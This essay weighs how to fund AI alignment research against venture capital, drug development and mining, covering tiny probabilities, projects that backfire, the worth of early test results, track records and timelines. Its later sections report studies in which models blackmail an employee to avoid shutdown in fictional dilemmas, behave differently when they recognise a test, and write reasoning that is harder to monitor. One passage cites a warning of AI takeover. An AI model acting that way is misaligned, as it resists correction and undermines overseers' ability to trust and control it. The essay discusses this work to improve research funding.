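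Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, calls it naive to put reducing extinction risk before everything else even at a probability of one in a quadrillion. He instead defends the main projects in the area by arguing that most views that reject them would also reject wearing a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, but denies that it justifies every sacrifice for a one in a million chance of a huge payoff. Fastening a seatbelt takes almost no effort. Venture capital is limited as a precedent in a similar way, because a good bet with a 5% chance of success doesn't show that every bet with the same expected value is good.

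### Averages that are infinite on paper

Startup returns seem to contradict the claim that commercial payoffs have a limit. Some power laws fitted to early-stage venture returns have an infinite average. In a power law, the chance that an investment returns more than *x* times its cost is proportional to 1/*x*^α, and the average is infinite if α is 1 or less.

Suppose the chance of an investment returning more than *x* times its cost is 1 in 2*x*, so that α is 1. Half of investments then make a profit, 5% return more than ten times their cost, 0.5% more than 100 times and 0.05% more than 1,000 times. The 5% matches some of the real data, and the half is close. Returns between 10 and 100 times the cost add about 1.15 times the cost to the average return. Returns between 100 and 1,000 times the cost are ten times rarer but ten times larger, so they add the same amount, as does each tenfold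 range above that. If returns have no upper limit, the average is therefore infinite.

Returns are limited in reality, because no company can be worth more than the economy it belongs to. The infinite average comes from extending the curve to returns that nobody could earn. If no investment can return more than 1,000 times its cost, the average in this example is 4.3 times the cost, and if the limit is a million times, the average is 7.8. Real funds earn less than either, so the curve is only an illustration.

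Making the limit a thousand times higher therefore less than doubles the average, because larger returns are also rarer, so an investor doesn't need to know exactly where the limit is. But in the argument from future lives, a project's chance of preventing extinction stays the same whether the future holds 10^13 lives or 10^16, so raising the estimate a thousandfold makes the project look a thousand times better. Pascal's mugger exploits this by naming a larger number whenever the victim hesitates.

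### When a bet can do harm

The calculations so far have assumed that a failed project costs only its budget. An unsuccessful search for gold just finds none, but alignment research can also do harm. For example, a researcher might publish a dangerous method, or a technique that makes AI systems more reliable might also make them more profitable and so intensify competition between the companies that build them.

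Commercial long shots can also hurt people. An experimental drug can injure the volunteers who take it, and a mine can poison a river. Limited liability caps shareholders' losses but does nothing to limit the harm to others. A donor who wants to do good has to count that harm as well, so an investor's accounts are a poor model for judging what to fund.

Suppose a $10 million alignment project has a 0.5% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, and a 0.1% chance of causing one. On average, it saves 32 million lives. If the chance of causing one is 0.6% instead, it causes eight million deaths on average. The $10 million could have saved 2,000 people elsewhere, which is far fewer than either figure. The decision to fund the project therefore depends on which of the two chances is larger, and there is no track record from which to estimate either.

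When the payoff is larger, smaller risks of harm matter. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1 in 4 million chance of preventing a catastrophe is enough to justify spending $10 million, but an equal chance of causing one would cancel the benefit. A donor who relies on very small chances of success must therefore be able to rule out equally small chances of harm.

An investor with stakes in 100 companies can lose only what the stakes cost, so one big success can pay for all the failures. No number of successful research projects would make up for one that caused a catastrophe, and funding more projects makes a catastrophe more likely. If a donor funds 100 projects and each independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one of them will.

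Drug developers are a better model here than venture capitalists. They test a compound on animals and then on a few dozen people before giving it to hundreds, and they look for harm before benefit. A funder of alignment research could likewise pay someone to look for ways a project might backfire, both before the project starts and before the researchers publish.

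## How quickly results arrive and whether the odds can be checked

Investors in all three industries often wait a decade or more to find out whether a bet has paid off. Alignment research isn't unusually slow by that standard.

Investors get intermediate results sooner, such as another funding round, a finished trial phase or a drill core. These results help them decide whether to continue because people have estimated how much each one changes the odds of final success. Alignment researchers also get early results, often faster than drug developers do, but nobody knows how much those results change the odds.

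### How much an early result changes the odds

Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied a Chicago venture firm that invests in very young companies. By December 2022, 26 of 89 companies it had funded had raised at least $10 million, and 13 of those 26 were worth more than three times what the firm had paid. Only six of the 63 companies that had raised less were worth that much.

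The table compares that result with results from drug development and mineral exploration. The drug figures use Chancellor's pass rates. The copper figures are Kreuzer and colleagues' estimates for a single prospect, so they are forecasts rather than measurements.

| Early result | Final success | Chance beforehand | Chance after a good result | Chance after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup raises $10 million | Stake worth over three times its cost | 21% | 50% | 10% |
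| Drug passes Phase II | Approval | 14% | 50% | about 0% |
| First four drill holes find ore | A mine | 1.6% | 26% | about 0% |

The startup result is probably less informative than it looks. None of the companies had gone public, so many of the valuations probably depended on the latest funding round. A company that raises a lot of money therefore tends to look valuable, even if it later fails.

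Follow-on funding also did not predict the firm's best investment, a company that raised less than $1 million and then sold for almost 70 times what the firm had paid. If all the stakes had been the same size, that company alone would have returned about two-thirds as much as the 26 well-funded ones combined.

### What a track record provides

A record of finished projects gives a funder a base rate. It also lets people compare forecasts with outcomes and eventually withdraw money from those who forecast badly. Venture capital has a very long record, but it has been much more useful for finding base rates than for identifying good forecasters.

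Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at a large, successful venture firm gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between the scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, so the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in returns. Companies that did extremely well had received much the same scores as companies that failed. The correlation was below 0.1 for a group of angel investors, who put their own money into startups.

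Those figures cover only companies the investors had already chosen, so judging the investors fairly also requires knowing what happened to the companies they rejected. Similarly, among students at a selective university, entrance exam marks may be poor predictors of who will get the best degree, even if the exam was good at keeping out weak applicants.

Jang and Kaplan had data on more than 8,000 companies that a venture capital firm considered. About 10% of them went on to raise at least $10 million from venture investors, compared with 15% of those the firm studied closely and then rejected, and 32% of those it funded. The firm's money may have helped, but Jang and Kaplan think the difference is more likely due to selection, partly because the firm gave its companies little operational help. So the firm could pick better companies than average, but about two-thirds of those it funded still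 raised less than $10 million.

The firm could also have chosen companies better. It scored them on their team, market, product and prospects for a sale or further funding. A high team score predicted that a company would raise its first $1 million, but not that it would raise $10 million or survive. The market and product scores predicted later success better.

Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, found that venture capital firms whose past funds did well usually did well again. According to the investment firm Moonfare, which cites their results, when a firm's fund was in the top quarter, its next fund was too 45.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Investors have to choose a new fund before they know how the previous one will end. An earlier version of the study found that venture returns still persisted when Harris and colleagues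 used only the information available at the time.

Results for individual investors are more lopsided. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) traced the careers of 16,425 US venture investors who had made at least one investment. Only 38% had ever had a success, defined as a company that went public, reached a billion-dollar valuation or sold for at least five times the capital it had raised. The top 5% of investors produced about 90% of the profits.

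The same researchers reported that 46% of venture professionals in middle and senior jobs never had a successful investment, a widely shared figure. According to Slashdot's *Nearly Half of US Venture Capital Professionals in Middle To Senior Positions*, the figure covers 12,069 people and counts a sale at twice the entry cost as a success.

Many of those people may have been unlucky. In Jackson and Strebulaev's data, investors made an average of eight investments, and about 15% of investments succeeded. If every investor had made exactly eight, each with a 15% chance of success, 27% of investors would have had no successes. Many made fewer than eight, which pushes the share higher.

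Skill is hard to detect in such short records. Investors with five past successes had a success rate of roughly 22%, compared with an average of about 15%. Distinguishing the two would take a record of about 180 investments, assuming a 5% risk of wrongly crediting an average investor and an 80% chance of spotting a good one.

Reputation also makes an investor's record harder to interpret. Each year Forbes magazine publishes the Midas List of the top 100 venture investors. Jackson and Strebulaev compared investors who barely made the list with those who barely missed it, and found that the ones on the list had more successes over the next few years. Making the list is unlikely to improve anyone's judgement, so the extra successes probably came from better access to promising startups.

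A venture investor who can't tell good companies from bad ones can still invest in many of them and estimate the average return from the base rate, but an alignment funder with equally poor judgement has no such average to rely on.

### Estimates with no record behind them

Chappell and Lewis disagree about how to treat a probability that has little evidence behind it. Chappell accepts chances far below Lewis's one in a million if the evidence for them is good. If astronomers had reliable models showing that a new asteroid-tracking programme had a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction, he would take the number at face value. He would call a chance "Pascalian" only if it was both extremely small and more or less made up, because a made-up number could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

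On this test, a chance is acceptable if it is either well grounded or not ridiculously tiny. An alignment project with a claimed 1% chance of success passes because 1% is large enough, even if the evidence for it is weak. But passing only shows that the project isn't a Pascal's mugging, and it could still be a poor use of money.

Lewis agreed that the evidence matters but preferred to account for it within the calculation. Someone who finds the case for AI risk outlandish should lower their probability estimate, by several orders of magnitude if necessary, and then act on the lower number. This would make a separate rule for poorly grounded probabilities unnecessary.

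Reviewers' errors can greatly reduce the chance that an approved proposal will succeed. Suppose one in 100 speculative proposals has a 5% chance of success and the other 99 have none. If a reviewer judges both good and bad proposals correctly 80% of the time, a proposal they approve has only about a 4% chance of being good, because bad proposals are so much more common. Its chance of success is therefore about 0.2%. If the reviewer were right 99% of the time, it would be 2.5%.

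Lewis's approach is more useful to a funder because it produces a number to compare with the break-even probability. But the size of the cut depends on how many proposals are good and how accurate the reviewers are. Venture investors can estimate both from past deals, while alignment funders mostly have to guess.

Uncertainty about the odds isn't always a reason to refuse a project. If a funder must pay the whole cost in advance, a project that is equally likely to have a 2% chance or no chance is worth the same as one with a known 1% chance. But if a cheap test can show which it is, staged funding makes the uncertain project worth more.

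### Alignment programmes that have ended

Nobody has a record of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, so there is no base rate for final success. Funders can still learn something from how past research programmes ended.

In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems built with standard machine learning. It kept most of the work private. At the end of 2019 it reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

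Soares didn't know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. The cause matters to anyone deciding what to fund next, because another team might succeed if the first executed the idea badly, but nobody should repeat the attempt if the theory was wrong. A drug company can face similar doubts after a failed trial, but it has a measured result that other people can examine. MIRI's verdict rested on its leaders' loss of confidence, and outsiders couldn't check it because they hadn't seen most of the work.

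Still, MIRI stopped after about three years, as staged funding requires. Soares gave slow progress as one reason, since researchers are "working under a deadline" and results may come too late. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports that MIRI had become more pessimistic that technical research would succeed in time, and then made policy and communications its main focus.

In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal view said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, even though it produced essentially nothing. It may have been, but good and bad long shots both usually fail, so we can't tell from a single failure which kind it was.

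Grantmakers also struggle to learn from their results. A part-time grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work, wrote that people who are bad at the job get little evidence of it from spending longer on each application. They have to rely on the opinions of senior grantmakers and other people in the field, and on careful reviews of past grants. The people giving those opinions haven't seen the final results either.

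The head of an AI policy group that depended on such funders compared them with a malaria charity, which can watch infection rates and gradually learn which grants work. A funder of AI policy research may not learn this until a catastrophe happens, when it's too late to choose different grants.

### Whether good test results predict success

Alignment researchers get their quickest results by testing current models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one of these, the model is about to be shut down and can prevent it by blackmailing an employee who is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests. The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training, measuring the amount of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

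| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| About the same amount, but the AI also reasons about its ethics | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The last two methods look equally good on these tests, but the model trained on advice did better in a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without solving it.

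Drug developers have had the same trouble with aducanumab. It cleared amyloid from the brain, the effect researchers were measuring, but there was no strong evidence that it helped patients, which was the goal.

The audits are a better guide than the original tests, but they still examine today's models, and in this case Anthropic was assessing its own. Kutasov and colleagues write that they have no systematic evidence about how their methods will work on more capable models, and that they can't rule out situations in which Claude would do something catastrophic.

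Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, about the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, he warns that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and may change a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits Kutasov's results, in which some kinds of training carried over to new situations and others didn't. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who also works at Anthropic, says he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

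A good test result should reassure a funder more when methods that will eventually fail rarely pass the same test. Suppose a method has a 2% chance of working on far more capable AI systems, and methods that would work pass today's tests 90% of the time. If methods that wouldn't work pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the chance from 2% to only 3%. If they pass just 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 27%. Drug developers can estimate such figures by looking back at drugs that passed Phase II and failed later. Alignment researchers can't until they see how methods that passed today's tests perform on much more capable systems.

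Models, unlike mineral deposits, may also recognise that they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), describes how the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers then altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being in a test, so that they could audit it properly.

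The tests may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which gives researchers less to read. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In response, Lindsey's team is developing ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

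### How much time is left to learn

A funder can learn from failure only if there is time for another attempt. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They relied heavily on an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

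The table shows how many attempts a funder could complete one after another, depending on how much time is left and how long each attempt takes. Lindsey's team now focuses on work that should produce results immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while MIRI's abandoned programme took about three years.

| Time left | 6 months per attempt | 18 months per attempt | 3 years per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
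| 1 year | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 years | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 years | 20 | 6 | 3 |

Forecasts of this kind change quickly. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many sceptics of the newest forecasts and a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

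A funder can allow for this without settling on a date, by multiplying a project's chance of success by the chance that it finishes in time. Suppose one project has a 5% chance of success but needs four years, and the funder thinks there is a 30% chance of having that long. Its overall chance is 1.5%. A two-year project with a 3% chance of success and a 60% chance of finishing in time is slightly better, at 1.8%.

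Some research groups have already moved towards quicker work. Nanda and Engels's team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now works on problems where it can measure progress. Lindsey's team has made a similar change. Venture capitalists and mining companies also moved towards investments that pay off sooner, which left less money for some slow but important work. Alignment problems that nobody can test on current models could lose funding in the same way.

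One reply to short forecasts is that AI will speed up alignment research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. Its best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements carried over to a test the AI hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

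Chen and colleagues chose problems for which public tests already existed, so the AI could check whether each attempt had worked. They note that automated research may be dangerous when people have to judge the results themselves, because they may miss the AI's mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary of the same work, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

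Faster alignment research helps less if AI development speeds up too. Suppose dangerous systems are four years away and each alignment attempt takes a year, so there is time for four attempts. If AI doubles the speed of both alignment research and AI development, the systems arrive in two years and each attempt takes six months, which still leaves time for only four. Funders gain attempts only if alignment research speeds up more than AI development does.

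### What alignment funders can copy

Alignment funders can start building a record by setting milestones, as venture investors do. A milestone is useful if a bad project would probably miss it, so publishing a paper is a weak choice. Kutasov's results suggest judging a training method on tests that the researchers didn't use while developing it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recommends measurable tasks, on today's models, that clearly connect to a specific safety goal.

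Funders can also record their forecasts before the results come in, as Open Philanthropy has done for grant milestones. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a scenario of AI progress and later graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later revised this to about 75%.

A grantmaker could also write down how each possible result would change the estimate of final success. As with oil prospects, the expected change must be zero. If the project is equally likely to pass or miss its milestone, and passing would raise the estimate from 2% to 3%, missing must lower it to 1%. A grantmaker who would still estimate 2% after a miss has made a mistake, and can find it without waiting for the final outcome.

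Stopping rules work best if the funder sets them before the work begins and has someone who didn't approve the grant apply them. They will still end some good projects. If projects have to pass three tests, and each test wrongly fails 20% of the good ones, only 51% of good projects will get through. The company that sold for almost 70 times its cost would have failed a rule that required it to raise more money. A funder can reduce this risk by allowing exceptions, with a written explanation for each.

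An outside review could test whether grantmakers choose consistently by asking several of them to score the same applications independently. Wide disagreement would show that at least some of their judgements were wrong, but agreement might only mean they shared the same assumptions. The head of the policy group mentioned earlier says that large AI safety funders use no formal criteria for most AI policy grants, and wants them to adopt written scoring systems.

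The venture firms' experience suggests that such scores may predict very little at first. But because the Chicago firm had kept its scores for 366 companies, Jang and Kaplan could discover years later that the team score predicted the biggest successes poorly.
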